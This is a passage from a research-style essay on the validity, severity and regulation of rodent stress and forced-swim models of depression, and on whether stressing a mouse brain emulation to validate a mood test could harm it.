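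Mallien and colleagues object that the law's severity categories rest on authority and human intuition. The law lists inescapable electric shock as a severe procedure, for example, but their group found that it had little effect on how mice behave in their home cages, and they would call it moderate. Their demand for evidence is reasonable, but home-cage behavior alone seems like too little evidence for downgrading a procedure meant to produce a state like depression.

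### How often the procedures work

The unpredictable stress procedure has a reputation for failing when a new laboratory tries it. Willner (2016), in *Reliability of the chronic mild stress model of depression*, surveyed 170 laboratories that had published on the procedure, and 71 replied. Of these, 53 said it worked reliably, 15 said it usually did, and three said they could not reproduce the characteristic effects.

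These numbers are probably too favorable. Willner, who developed the milder version of the procedure, contacted only laboratories that had published a study using it, so he would have missed any that tried it, found no effect and gave up. More than half of the laboratories he contacted did not answer. Markov and Novosadova (2022), in *Chronic Unpredictable Mild Stress Model of Depression*, consider the procedure the best animal model of depression but warn that the slightest changes in design affect it.

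Results vary partly with mouse strain. The 2026 review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* lists C57BL/6 mice among the strains in which unpredictable stress may have limited effects. Erkizia-Santamaría and colleagues used that strain, which may help explain why their two shorter schedules had so little effect. They also note that control animals can become stressed when housed in the same room as stressed ones, which would hide a difference between the groups.

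Most of the evidence comes from males, although depression is more common in women. Social defeat is especially hard to use on females because male mice rarely attack them. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* describes two ways around this, which are masking the female's scent and artificially activating a part of the male's hypothalamus that triggers aggression.

Even genetically identical mice respond very differently to social defeat, and the share that turns out susceptible varies widely between studies. It was 31 of 40 in *Insight into the metabolic mechanism of Diterpene Ginkgolides on antidepressant effects* and about 70% in *Blockade of interleukin-6 receptor in the periphery*. Among adolescent mice, it was 41% of defeated males and 28% of stressed females in *Distinctive behavioral and neurochemical profile of social stress*. It was only 8 of 30 in the study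 where most mice were resilient, and the researchers suggest that their five-minute daily attacks were too short.

### What an unreliable procedure costs

When a procedure works on only some animals, the average effect shrinks. Suppose a mood test score drops by one standard deviation in animals whose mood has fallen and stays the same in the others. If a fraction *r* of the stressed animals respond, the average drop is *r* standard deviations, and the number of animals needed per group rises from 16 to about 16/*r*².

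Researchers can avoid some of that by stressing a larger group, running the social interaction test, and keeping only the susceptible animals. With this screening, they need to stress about 16/*r* animals.

| Share that responds | Animals to stress if all stay in the analysis | Animals to stress if researchers keep only responders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 78% | 27 | 21 |
| 41% | 97 | 40 |
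| 27% | 225 | 60 |

Researchers commonly screen mice after social defeat. In *d-Serine produces antidepressant-like effects in mice through suppression of BDNF signaling pathway*, researchers removed every resilient mouse after 14 days of defeat. Those mice had been through the same attacks as the others but contributed nothing to the rest of the experiment. A full count of the harm has to include them, along with the mice that researchers drop because of wounds.

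Screening also makes validating a mood test circular again, because the team would use one disputed test, the interaction ratio, to decide which animals are in a low mood, and then check a second test against that decision. Some mice may have been wary of strangers before the attacks, and screening would select those too.

Without screening, a normal score from stressed animals is as hard to interpret as it was in Hales and colleagues' work with the restraint tube. Erkizia-Santamaría and colleagues' middle schedule, for example, appeared to work according to one test but not another. The obvious remedy is to lengthen the schedule, add stressors and isolate the animals until every test agrees. A laboratory that can't get a reliable effect from mild treatment therefore has a standing reason to use harsher treatment.

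Inbred mice share their genes but not their experiences, whereas copies of an emulated brain made from one saved state start out identical. If the simulation has no random element and all the copies get the same inputs, they will all respond or none will, so running sixteen of them would give the same result sixteen times. A team could find a susceptible copy and reuse it, which would avoid stressing copies that don't respond, but it would mean deliberately choosing the subject that is easiest to make miserable.

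### Which stressors need a body

Nobody has stressed an emulation, so we can only infer from animals which parts of these procedures would affect one. Lack of control seems the most likely to carry over. In learned helplessness experiments, animals that can escape the shocks don't become helpless. Gencturk and Unal report that lack of control matters more than the type or intensity of the unpleasant event. Researchers have also produced the effect in people with unsolvable anagrams, which involve no physical harm. An emulation could face the same situation in any simulated world where its actions stopped making a difference, provided it could learn that they had.

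Unpredictability would be just as easy to program, but it may not be essential. Mallien and colleagues restrained mice for an hour every day, and the mice lost some of their preference for sweetened water even though the schedule was regular. The effect of duration depends more on the model. A copy can run for six simulated weeks, but if its synapses can't change with experience, the sixth week may affect it no more than the first.

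Most of the standard stressors work through the body. Food and water deprivation is the most common one in rat studies, according to *Comparative Efficacy of Animal Depression Models and Antidepressant Treatment*. Taking virtual food away from an emulation would do nothing unless the model included something like falling blood sugar and the neurons that respond to it. Damp bedding, cold and tail pinches need simulated skin. Social defeat needs at least a simulated attacker and an emulation that can see, smell and touch it and feel pain. Bite wounds would also need simulated tissue and an immune system.

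Hormones and immune signals are a harder problem, because they are part of how the animal responds to stress. According to its title, the interleukin-6 receptor study mentioned above found that blocking this immune receptor outside the brain had antidepressant effects in mice. If so, some of what maintains a defeated mouse's state happens outside the brain, and a model of neurons alone would omit it.

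Mallien and colleagues found that restraint lowered the preference for sweetened water without measurably raising stress hormone traces, while corticosterone in the drinking water raised the traces sharply and barely changed the preference. In that experiment, the loss of interest in sweet water did not follow hormone levels, so a brain emulation without adrenal glands might still show it. This evidence is weak, because another laboratory did see a clear drop in preference with corticosterone.

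A mouse emulation running alone in a simulated arena has no cage mates unless someone builds them, so it might be socially isolated by default. If isolation contributed to the effects of the harshest schedule, as Erkizia-Santamaría and colleagues believe, control copies that a team assumes are unstressed could be under stress from the start.

If a team put a copy without a detailed body through six weeks of unpredictable stress and its mood alarm stayed silent, the alarm might be faulty, the copy might have no moods, or the stressors might never have reached the copy. The team might well intensify the stressors to find out. Mallien and colleagues cut the corticosterone treatment short after they saw females circling in their cages and moving less. A copy without a detailed body might show no such signs, so the team would be relying on the alarm it was still trying to validate to tell when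 to stop.

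## Forced swimming and the idea of despair

Many researchers have used the forced swim test to check whether weeks of stress have lowered a mouse's mood. The test takes minutes and needs only a container of water and a way to time how long the mouse floats. It might also appeal to a team with a mouse emulation, since a virtual version would need little beyond simulated water. But few animal tests have drawn as much criticism, and in recent years governments, funders and drug companies have restricted or abandoned it.

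### How floating came to mean giving up

The first modern antidepressants reached patients around 1960, and drug companies soon wanted a quick way to find more. Roger Porsolt, who did research for two such companies, published the forced swim test with colleagues in 1977 as a screen for candidate drugs. The idea of despair came from rats that Porsolt saw stop moving during a water maze experiment. It seemed to him that they "had simply given up hope", according to his recollection quoted in *Validity arguments on the legitimacy and ethics of the forced swim test* (Han, 2026). Many researchers came to call the forced swim test the behavioral despair test.

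Many laboratories treat a two-day version of the test as standard for rats, which *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* (Becker, Mallien and colleagues, 2023) describes. Researchers put the rat in a cylinder of water for 15 minutes on one day and five minutes on the next. At first it swims and tries to climb the walls. Later it mostly floats, moving only enough to keep its nose above the surface. To test a drug, researchers inject it between the two swims and time how long the rat floats in the second. Mice usually spend no more than six minutes in the water.

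Porsolt's group defended the name on the grounds that a wide range of antidepressants made rats and mice float less, which it took as support for reading the floating as lowered mood or hopelessness. It also linked the test to learned helplessness, the passivity that Seligman saw in dogs given electric shocks. In both cases an animal finds that nothing it does helps, and it stops trying. Porsolt's group did not cite Harry Harlow's work on infant monkeys, but Han suspects it was also an influence, because researchers of the time described separated infants as passing from protest to despair.

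The comparison with learned helplessness is flawed because the passive dogs received shocks they could have escaped, whereas a rat in the cylinder cannot escape, so it loses nothing and saves energy when it stops struggling. Willner considered the link unjustified. He also objected that the whole analogy with depression depends on the animal being unable or unwilling to keep up an effort.

### Despair or saving energy

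In 1978 Hawkins and colleagues repeated Porsolt's experiment and found signs that rats were less stressed in the sessions where they floated more. They concluded that floating is an adaptive response to a stressful situation. Marc Molendijk and Ronald de Kloet revived this argument in 2015. In their view, the rat learns that struggling doesn't get it out of the water and then rests.

A floating rat could be both coping and in despair. Coping describes what floating does for the rat and despair describes how the rat feels, so a rat could float because that is sensible and still feel wretched the whole time. The two readings nevertheless lead to different predictions, and researchers can test some of them.

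Warm water should make the swim less unpleasant, so if floating expresses despair, rats should float less in it. If floating saves energy, they should float more, because a rat that isn't losing heat doesn't need to move to stay warm. Becker and colleagues cite several studies that found more floating in water near the temperature at which rats stay warm without effort. This favors the view that floating is a way of coping, although the Animals in Science Committee, which independently advises the British government, cautions in its *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023) that the relation between temperature and behavior in the test is not straightforward.

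The timing of drug effects is also evidence against the despair reading, at least if floating is meant to model depression. Most antidepressants take several weeks to help a patient, but they reduce floating when a rat receives them within the 24 hours before the test. The coping reading fits this timing better, since it requires only that the drugs change how long an animal keeps trying.

The best evidence that floating has something to do with depression is the variety of treatments that reduce it. They include electroconvulsive therapy and REM sleep deprivation, which have little in common with a pill except that they also help some depressed patients. But this shows only that floating is sensitive to things that help patients, and a floating rat could still be healthy. Caffeine helps sleepy people and may also make well-rested people type faster, but that doesn't make slow typing a kind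 of sleepiness. The committee mentions a related possibility, that antidepressants switch on mechanisms that compensate for depression rather than removing its cause.

On balance, the coping interpretation fits more of the findings. It does not imply that the rat is content, and apart from the signs of lower stress that Hawkins and colleagues reported, little of this evidence bears on how a rat feels while it floats.

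For a long time the argument barely affected how researchers wrote up their results. Molendijk and de Kloet counted how published papers interpreted floating. From 2014 to 2018, 72% of papers treated it as depression-like behavior, and 10% interpreted it as coping or something else. From 2018 to 2020 the shares were 58% and 14%. Nearly all the rest used floating to judge possible antidepressants.

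### Using the test as a model of depression

The test was not especially popular until the 2000s, when geneticists adopted it. They were altering mouse genes that might play a role in depression and needed to know whether the altered mice had become depressed. Cryan and Mombereau listed 40 strains of modified mice with depression-like traits, and researchers had used the swim test on 35 of them. Han points out that this probably influenced ideas about the genetics of depression, because how long mice floated could partly determine which genes seemed relevant.

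The evidence for this use is the weakest. A gene change that made a mouse tire sooner, or learn faster that there was no way out, could also make it float longer. The psychiatrists Eric Nestler and Steven Hyman wrote that the swim test is not a model of depression. The committee reviewed 18 British licenses that authorized the test. None of the licenses that mentioned depression explained which of its many diagnostic features floating was supposed to correspond to, or why floating could not reflect some other disorder that affects movement or thinking.

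Some researchers also used the test to study anxiety. The committee found no scientific justification for that, and drugs that relieve anxiety but not depression do not reduce floating.

A team that read an emulated mouse's floating as a sign of low mood would be making the same inference as the geneticists.

### Using the test to find drugs

The test does much better as a drug screen. The committee lists published reports of reduced floating for every class of licensed antidepressant. Willner doubted the theory but noted that a drug's strength in the test correlates with its strength in patients, which nobody had then shown for any other animal model of depression. A screen can work even if the animals aren't depressed, as long as the drugs that help people also change what the animals do.

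Some of that record comes from adjusting the test. The early version gave negative results for some SSRIs, the group of antidepressants that includes Prozac. Researchers then used deeper water, timed swimming and climbing separately from floating, and detected effects they had missed. Most users of the test regarded this as calibration. Emily Trunnell, a neuroscientist who leads the campaign against the test at the animal rights organization PETA, regards it as changing the experiment until it gives the desired result. Calibrating a test on known drugs is normal, but the results for those drugs are then no longer independent evidence that the test works.

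The sharpest disagreement is over new drugs. Kara and colleagues (2018) pooled mouse studies of established antidepressants. The committee cites them for the view that the test can show whether a compound is likely to act as an antidepressant, though not how long it will take to work. Trunnell and Carvalho (2021) examined how well the test identifies new antidepressants and concluded that it is not a reliable tool for drug companies. An earlier PETA analysis of public data from such companies put the test's "predictive efficacy" at less than 50%.

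These findings can all be true. Suppose a company tests 100 compounds, 10 of which would help patients, and the test picks nine of those 10 along with 18 of the other 90. The test would have an excellent record with real antidepressants, yet only nine of the 27 compounds it picked, or one in three, would help patients. The company would still do better than by choosing at random, which would give it one in ten. So a success rate below 50% among the compounds picked doesn't show that a screen is useless unless we also know how many of the candidates would have worked.

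Nobody can directly measure how often the swim test rejects good drugs, because companies rarely give patients a compound that has failed its early tests. It is also hard to count the ineffective drugs that pass. Trunnell and Carvalho rely partly on compounds that did well in the test and never became antidepressants, but companies drop compounds for many reasons. The committee's references include a history of sibutramine, which ended up as an obesity drug. Becker and colleagues caution that the favorable evidence may be skewed, because researchers are less likely to publish studies in which an antidepressant had no effect.

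The committee concluded that the test may be justifiable for drug screening but that nobody can be sure it will detect antidepressants that work in new ways. That is a serious limitation, because patients who don't respond to existing antidepressants need new kinds.

### Using the test as a source of stress

Researchers also force animals to swim to stress them, and then study their hormones, brains or later behavior. This use avoids the dispute over despair because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the floating. But it is doubtful whether a few minutes in a cylinder resembles the stress that makes people ill. Stressors that differ in kind, length and intensity produce different biological responses, and the committee found that license holders did not always explain why swimming was the right stressor.

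Molendijk and de Kloet would keep the test for studying how animals cope with sudden stress. Commons and colleagues, who share their view of floating, suggest using it to investigate unhelpful responses to stress in autism. Both groups reject the old interpretation of floating, but their proposals would still put rats through the same procedure.

### How severe is the swim?

Most of the people the committee consulted said the test causes animals moderate harm, but some called the harm mild and others severe. The committee noted that people who want to use the test may underestimate the harm and that opponents may overestimate it. European law lists swimming to exhaustion as severe and does not mention swims with a time limit.

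To try to settle the matter, Becker and colleagues compared rats that only swam, in water at 25 °C, with rats that also received injections of salt water, rats that also received the antidepressant imipramine, and control rats that the researchers only handled and rubbed with a towel. In one experiment they measured traces of stress hormones in the droppings. In a second they measured body temperature and burrowing, and in a third they measured behaviors including nest building, movement in an open arena and preference for water sweetened with saccharin.

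The only effect the researchers found in every group of swimmers was a drop in body temperature. They measured temperature in females only, whose bodies had cooled to about 29 °C after the 15-minute swim and about 32.5 °C after the five-minute swim the next day. The researchers dried the rats and warmed them under a red lamp for half an hour, and in a separate check the rats were back to 38 °C within an hour of the long swim. Rats that only swam burrowed, built nests and moved around as much as the controls, and their stress hormone traces were no higher. They also kept their strong preference for saccharin. The rats on imipramine did worse: they ate less, lost some weight and had higher hormone traces at some of the times the researchers checked.

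Becker and colleagues concluded that the test should be rated moderate because it cools the rats briefly but markedly. They suggested that warmer water might lower the rating to mild. But rats float more in warm water, so researchers would first have to check that the test still detects antidepressants.

These results are good evidence that the procedure is milder than the word "despair" suggests. They are weaker evidence about the swim itself because, apart from temperature, the researchers measured only what happened afterwards. Earlier studies found that swimming raises stress hormones in the blood, and in one of them the rats took 135 minutes to recover. The study could also have missed modest effects. The rats lived in pairs, so each cage counted as one subject in the saccharin test, with 12 cages per group when the researchers combined the sexes. With groups that size, a simple two-group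 comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.15 standard deviations, although repeated measurements on the same cages help somewhat. Many of the males would not burrow even before the experiment, so the burrowing results come from females alone.

Not every laboratory takes as much care. The British licenses that the committee reviewed allowed water temperatures from 16 to 30 °C, with little explanation. Some appeared to provide warming only for animals that researchers had to take out early. The committee also mentions reports from Australia of animals that died after inhaling water. British regulators' records, which go back to July 2021, show no rodent deaths after the test.

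The saccharin result also matters for validation. Becker and colleagues think the standard swim is too mild and brief to cause anhedonia, so it is a poor way to lower an animal's mood for weeks. They cite an earlier study in which repeated cold-water swims reduced rats' preference for sugar water, but that experiment was harsher. When a laboratory stresses mice for six weeks and then makes them swim for six minutes, it does most of the harm before the swim.

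### Who has stopped, and what remains allowed

PETA's public campaign began in 2018. From 1988 to 2017 the English-language media ran about nine articles a year on the test, and most were neutral or favorable. In the four years after a PETA report in November 2018 they ran 334 articles, mostly negative. PETA says it has persuaded 13 large drug companies to stop using the test, and a few universities no longer approve it. PETA has had much less success with medicines regulators and journals.

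In October 2019 campaigners in New Zealand petitioned their parliament to ban the forced swim test. The select committee heard from Craig Johnson, an animal welfare scientist at Massey University, who opposed banning a single test, partly because it is hard to define exactly what the law would forbid. The committee decided against legislation. It noted that researchers in New Zealand seldom used the test, and it preferred to educate the ethics boards that approve experiments.

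The British committee's report, published in July 2023, advised the regulator not to allow the test as a model of depression, including in genetically altered mice, or for studies of anxiety. It did not rule out using the test for drug screening and stress research, because it found no accepted animal-free alternative. Some license holders told the committee that other animal tests they might use instead, such as hanging mice by the tail or giving electric shocks, could be worse.

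In December 2023 Australia's medical research funder, the National Health and Medical Research Council, adopted a similar policy with stricter conditions (NHMRC, 2023). It barred the test in new projects as a model of depression and for anxiety research. For any other purpose, researchers must have robust evidence that the test is valid and a compelling argument that alternatives won't do. Those already using it had to review their projects within three months and justify continuing. The statement lists AbbVie and Pfizer among the companies that have abandoned the test. New South Wales went further and banned it in March 2024.

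Also in March 2024, Britain's Home Office stopped granting licenses for the test as a model of depression. The UK Government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025), a strategy for phasing out animal experiments, added that the regulator should presume by default that the test fails the legal comparison of harm and benefit. It also set a target of supporting the validation of alternatives for the remaining uses by the end of the current parliament. According to the Home Office's *Animal Experiments* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, British laboratories reported 250 procedures with the test in 2024. Licenses authorizing it had fallen from nine to three, and all three will expire by 2028.

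That date is not a ban, because the Home Office can still issue new licenses for the two remaining uses.

| Use | Britain | NHMRC-funded projects in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Model of depression | no new licenses | barred in new projects |
| Anxiety research | not among the permitted uses | barred in new projects |
| Screening antidepressants | possible with strong justification and no non-animal alternative | possible with robust evidence of validity and no adequate alternative |
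| Biology of stress | possible on the same terms as screening | possible on the same terms as screening |

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister. Patrick Vallance, one of the ministers who signed the strategy, resigned, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026). Burnham closed the science department behind the strategy, according to pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*. It is unclear whether the new government will keep the strategy's targets.

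The licensing rule looks more secure. The Home Office, which licenses animal research, adopted it four months before Starmer's government took office, so the rule has already survived one change of government. PBS's *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* reported that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, also kept her job under Burnham. His government does not appear to have said anything specifically about the test, so the rule probably stands.

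### Doubt and concern together

Scientists had known since 1978 the main objection to interpreting the animals' behavior as despair, but the test still grew more popular for decades. Han argues that the test's legitimacy depended on practical, social and ethical considerations as well as on its validity. It was cheap, quick and familiar. Academic criticism alone did little to displace it, and some critics proposed new uses for it.

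PETA called the test cruel, but it also made that criticism, sending drug companies a six-page document by Trunnell that was largely about validity. The argument is that a regulator may allow an experiment that distresses animals only if the expected benefit outweighs the harm. If the test doesn't measure what researchers say it measures, the benefit is small and even moderate distress is too much. The Australian code on animal research goes further and forbids projects that are not scientifically valid, however mildly they affect the animals.

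Han explains persuasively how the arguments fitted together but can't establish how much each one influenced the companies. Trunnell told Han it is hard to know whether companies agreed about the science or just wanted to avoid bad publicity from PETA, though some did say that the test wasn't useful. Academic researchers were slower to respond. Han counted 653 papers mentioning the test in 2020, 622 in 2021 and 574 in 2022, a fall of about 12% in two years.

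### Which objections apply to an emulation

The doubts about validity would be stronger for an emulated mouse. Floating saves a living mouse energy and heat, but an emulated mouse whose simulated body never tires or cools would have no such reason to float. Its movements might also come from a trained controller, as with Eon's virtual fly. The test's success with drugs would do little to support its validity if the emulation had no serotonin or dopamine systems for the drugs to act on.

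The physical harms would mostly disappear, because a copy can't inhale water or get dangerously cold unless someone models lungs and body temperature. Becker and colleagues based their rating of moderate on the cooling, so we can't infer anything about a copy from that rating. The test would still be inescapable, and British guidance rates it as moderate for that reason. Whether the test would wrong a copy depends on whether the copy can feel distress, and we can't learn that from the test itself.

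The pressures that have kept the test in use would be stronger in software, where repeating it would cost almost nothing. Some pressures against it would be weaker, because the British and Australian rules cover animals, not programs. Still, an institution could apply the Australian code's rule on validity to emulations without first deciding whether they can suffer. It would only need to ask whether floating in a simulated tank measures mood, and nobody currently has evidence that it does.

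## Whether distress in an emulation would matter morally

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. The review *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) says philosophers generally treat the ability to feel states such as pain as enough for moral status. Many people would add that nothing bad can happen to a being that feels nothing. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper on how to value many copies of one mind, treats it as obvious that emulations presumably carry no ethical weight if they aren't conscious. So whether six weeks of simulated stress would wrong a mouse emulation depends largely on whether the emulation would feel it, which nobody knows how to determine.

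### Sandberg's principle

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, proposed what he calls a principle of analogy. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that researchers should assume an emulation might have the same kind of mind as the animal or person it copies, and treat it accordingly. They would then owe a mouse emulation whatever they owe a living mouse, and a human emulation whatever they owe a person.

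The principle rests partly on what an emulation is. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's description of a model with essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, from which the brain's higher-level functions follow. If feeling is one of those functions, the emulation would feel too. Sandberg admits that this depends on unproven philosophical assumptions, such as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. He sees emulation research as a way to test these assumptions.

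In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg also predicts that people won't agree on whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it, and he recommends being "better safe than sorry". A team that is kind to a copy that feels nothing loses some computing time and some experiments, but it may hurt a copy for weeks if it treats one that can feel as a mere program.

Sandberg doesn't extend this caution to every program. He recalls switching off his office computer and wondering whether he had killed the neural network running on it. He decided the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing underfoot.

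His other worry is that the people who build the models find it convenient to think that a simulation cannot feel, because they then avoid an awkward discussion and the extra work that would follow. Once a laboratory has decided that its models don't matter morally, many people have a reason not to change that decision.

Jung, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulated brain networks reflecting progression of Parkinson's disease* that doctors need a medical justification to intervene in a patient's brain, whereas simulated networks "have no such limitations regarding virtual interventions", such as cutting out part of the brain. That is surely right for their model, which divides the brain into 82 or 114 regions and simulates the average activity of each. But they don't say how detailed a simulation would have to be before interventions needed justification. A laboratory that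 had intervened freely for years would have to change its habits just when its models had become good enough to be valuable.

If emulated mice had the same protections as living ones, researchers could still stress them for weeks when the expected benefit was large enough, as ethics committees already allow with living mice. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that there may be reason to be stricter with digital minds, because it may be easier to build ones that serve an important purpose without suffering. That would leave fewer excuses for harming them.

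In MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, Michael Cook rejects moral concern for emulations. He argues that if respect for a being should be proportional to its consciousness, as the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer held, software would have enforceable rights. He finds that absurd and concludes that we should rethink the premise, and with it the idea of animal rights. But this argument assumes the point in dispute, that it is absurd to worry about a working copy of a mouse's brain, so it will only persuade people who already agree. Cook also bets that such copies will never exist, which may be right but is a separate objection.

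### Does the same organization feel the same?

The philosopher David Chalmers made the best-known argument that software could feel. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behavior can't change, because each chip passes on the same signals.

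Suppose someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon, and the all-silicon person at the end feels nothing. Then experience must either vanish at one particular replacement, which would make it depend on a single neuron, or fade gradually. If it fades, someone halfway through the process looks at a tomato and sincerely reports seeing bright red, but sees a washed-out pink. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a person who reasons normally, and whose brain isn't malfunctioning, could be so wrong about their own experience.

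In another version of the thought experiment, the person keeps both a brain circuit and its silicon duplicate, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, the tomato would look a different color after each flip of the switch, and the person would never notice. Chalmers concludes that experience is fully determined by functional organization, meaning which parts affect which others and how.

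The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that the fading qualia argument relies on the testimony of a person whose neurons have been half replaced with silicon. Someone who doubts that silicon can feel has no reason to trust that testimony, since the person would say the same things either way. Chalmers uses the argument to support the principle that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that this principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells are conscious, because the laws of nature might not allow other materials to have the right organization.

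In the thought experiment, every neuron has its own physical replacement, whereas in an emulation, processors take turns calculating what millions of neurons would do. Someone could therefore accept that a brain made of chips would be conscious but doubt that an emulation would be. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that computer processors could in principle support conscious experience, and that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

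The philosopher John Searle was the most prominent opponent of this view. He held that brains produce minds through biological causal powers that a program lacks. He thought a simulated brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticizes Searle for asserting these powers without explaining them.

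A simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by the right steps. Chalmers is right if distress is like addition in this way, rather than like wetness, as Searle holds. I know of no experiment that settles which it is.

Eric Mandelbaum gives a more specific version of the biological view in a 2022 argument that Chomanski summarizes. Neurons constantly convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and consciousness might arise from that conversion and depend on the particular hardware that carries it out. Chomanski infers that a conscious emulation would need detail below the level of the whole neuron. If so, the minimal emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define, which models each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, would feel nothing, however well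 it reproduced behavior.

Some arguments for protecting emulations are moral rather than metaphysical. Aaronson asks whether drawing the line at biology would be a "meatist" double standard. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Their principle rules out prejudice against silicon, but it doesn't answer Searle, who denied that the experience would be the same.

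Sandberg hopes that a human emulation would help show whether emulations can suffer, because researchers could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of a person would say yes if the person would, so Chalmers and Searle would predict the same answer even though they disagree about whether the emulation would be conscious. A "no" would be more informative. A mouse emulation could not answer the question.

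### The dilemma

The team that wants a mood alarm can't simply wait for philosophers to agree, because its experiment requires the copy to resemble a mouse in exactly the respect that raises the moral worry. Cook puts the difficulty in a few words when he remarks that a brain emulation for testing drugs would be useful as long as it could suffer. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A stress experiment tells the team about an emulation's mood only if the emulation reproduces the processes that make up low mood in the original.
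2. If the emulation reproduces those processes, the reasons for thinking that the stressed original suffers also apply to the emulation.
3. If those reasons apply, stressing the emulation may harm it.

The experiment is therefore either uninformative or possibly harmful. To avoid this dilemma, the team would need a copy that is good enough for the experiment and safe to stress.

A program trained on videos of stressed mice would act like a stressed mouse without having a mood. Eon's virtual fly walks with the help of trained controllers, which shows how little behavior can reveal about a brain model. The Carboncopies Foundation would ask, among other things, whether a digital fly's internal state changes as a living fly's does, which a mood alarm would also require.

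A model that only imitates behavior might still spare some living mice by predicting how they would respond to a new stress schedule. Bostrom and Shulman accept a similar substitution in entertainment, where they think systems that mimic suffering but have no welfare could replace ones that suffer. But a model that only imitates behavior has no mood for the alarm to detect, so its usefulness doesn't refute the first premise.

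"Mood" can mean both a lasting state that shifts many of an animal's responses and what it feels like to be in that state. If Searle or Mandelbaum is right, an emulation could have the state without the feeling. It would drink less sugar water and treat ambiguous tones as threats, and the alarm would detect the change, but nobody would suffer. In that case, the second premise is too strong.

We think stressed mice suffer because of how they behave, because their brains have circuits like the ones involved in our own moods, and because they are living animals that share ancestors with us. A good emulation would match the behavior and the circuits, but it would not be alive. Chalmers would say that this does not weaken the case that the emulation suffers, while Searle would say that it leaves almost no case. The premise should therefore be that some of these reasons apply to the emulation.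 That is enough to make harm possible, and the team cannot confirm that the emulation feels no distress.

A brain simulation can be useful even if it is so crude that almost nobody would suspect it of suffering. In the study by Jung and colleagues, measures taken from simulated networks distinguished 60 people with Parkinson's disease from 51 healthy people, while the same measures taken directly from their brain scans did not. The comparison favors the simulations, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the largest difference, but the simulations were still informative.

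A team could test its mood alarm on a similarly crude mouse model to learn whether the alarm responds to that model's version of low mood. The team would then have to show that low mood looks the same in the detailed copies it wants to monitor. The obvious way to show this is to stress the detailed copies, which raises the same dilemma again.

There might be an intermediate level of detail at which a copy reproduces moods realistically but feels nothing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it isn't yet clear whether a faithful emulation needs only neuron-by-neuron reconstruction or must also include individual molecules and their shapes. Nobody knows how much detail feeling requires either, so we can't say whether such a level exists. Bostrom and Shulman's view that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity would rule out such consciousness in today's simplest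 models, but the view sets no exact threshold.

A crude copy that could feel might also be worse off than a faithful one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, compares the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered with cognitive and emotional deficits that they would also experience. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, raise the possibility of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can't undergo or imagine. Sandberg's principle is a poor guide here, because a team that asked only what would distress a living mouse might overlook what distressed a damaged copy.

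The dilemma therefore holds in a weaker form. Nobody can currently promise that an experiment that could validate the mood test for detailed emulations would be harmless.

### What the team stands to gain and lose

Two unknowns decide how the experiment turns out: whether the copy can suffer, and whether the test tracks the copy's state.

| | The test tracks the copy's state | The test does not track the copy's state |
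|---|---|---|
| **The copy can suffer** | Gain: an alarm that can protect later copies. Cost: the distress of the copies used to validate it. | Gain: at best, the team learns to drop the test. Cost: the same distress, and false reassurance if the team misses the failure. |
| **The copy cannot suffer** | Gain: a harmless way to study how mood circuits change behavior. Risk: the team protects copies that don't need it. | Gain: almost nothing. Risk: wasted computing and misleading results about mood. |

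The worst outcome is that the copies suffer and the test fails without anyone noticing. The team would have distressed some copies to validate the test, and would then run many more for months, assuming they were fine because the test detected no distress. The best outcome for neuroscience would be that the copies have moods they don't feel and the test works. Researchers could then stress them as much as they liked and learn about the circuits involved.

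The experiment helps the team only with the second unknown. If the stressed copies score lower than the others, that is some evidence that the test tracks something, but not that the copies feel anything, because a copy with an unfelt low mood would get the same score as a miserable one. Even after a successful experiment, the team would not know whether it had hurt anyone.

It might seem that a low probability of feeling at least makes the experiment easier to justify. Whether it does depends on the purpose. Let *p* be the probability that the copies can suffer, and *q* the probability that the test works on copies that can. Let *H* be the distress that validation causes, and *B* the distress that a working alarm would later prevent in other copies. The expected reduction in distress is then

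*p* × (*q* × *B* − *H*).

The probability *p* that emulations feel anything multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it changes the size of the net benefit but not whether it is positive. If *q* is 0.3, the alarm has to prevent more than three times as much distress as the validation causes, whether *p* is 50% or 1%. A team therefore can't defend stressing copies to protect other copies by arguing that copies probably feel nothing, because copies that feel nothing don't need the alarm.

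The calculation changes if the experiment has a benefit that doesn't depend on the copies' feelings, such as a better antidepressant for people. A low *p* then reduces the expected harm but not the medical benefit. The calculation also depends on the assumption that preventing distress in one copy can make up for causing it in another, which many ethicists would dispute.

### Why a doubtful harm still counts

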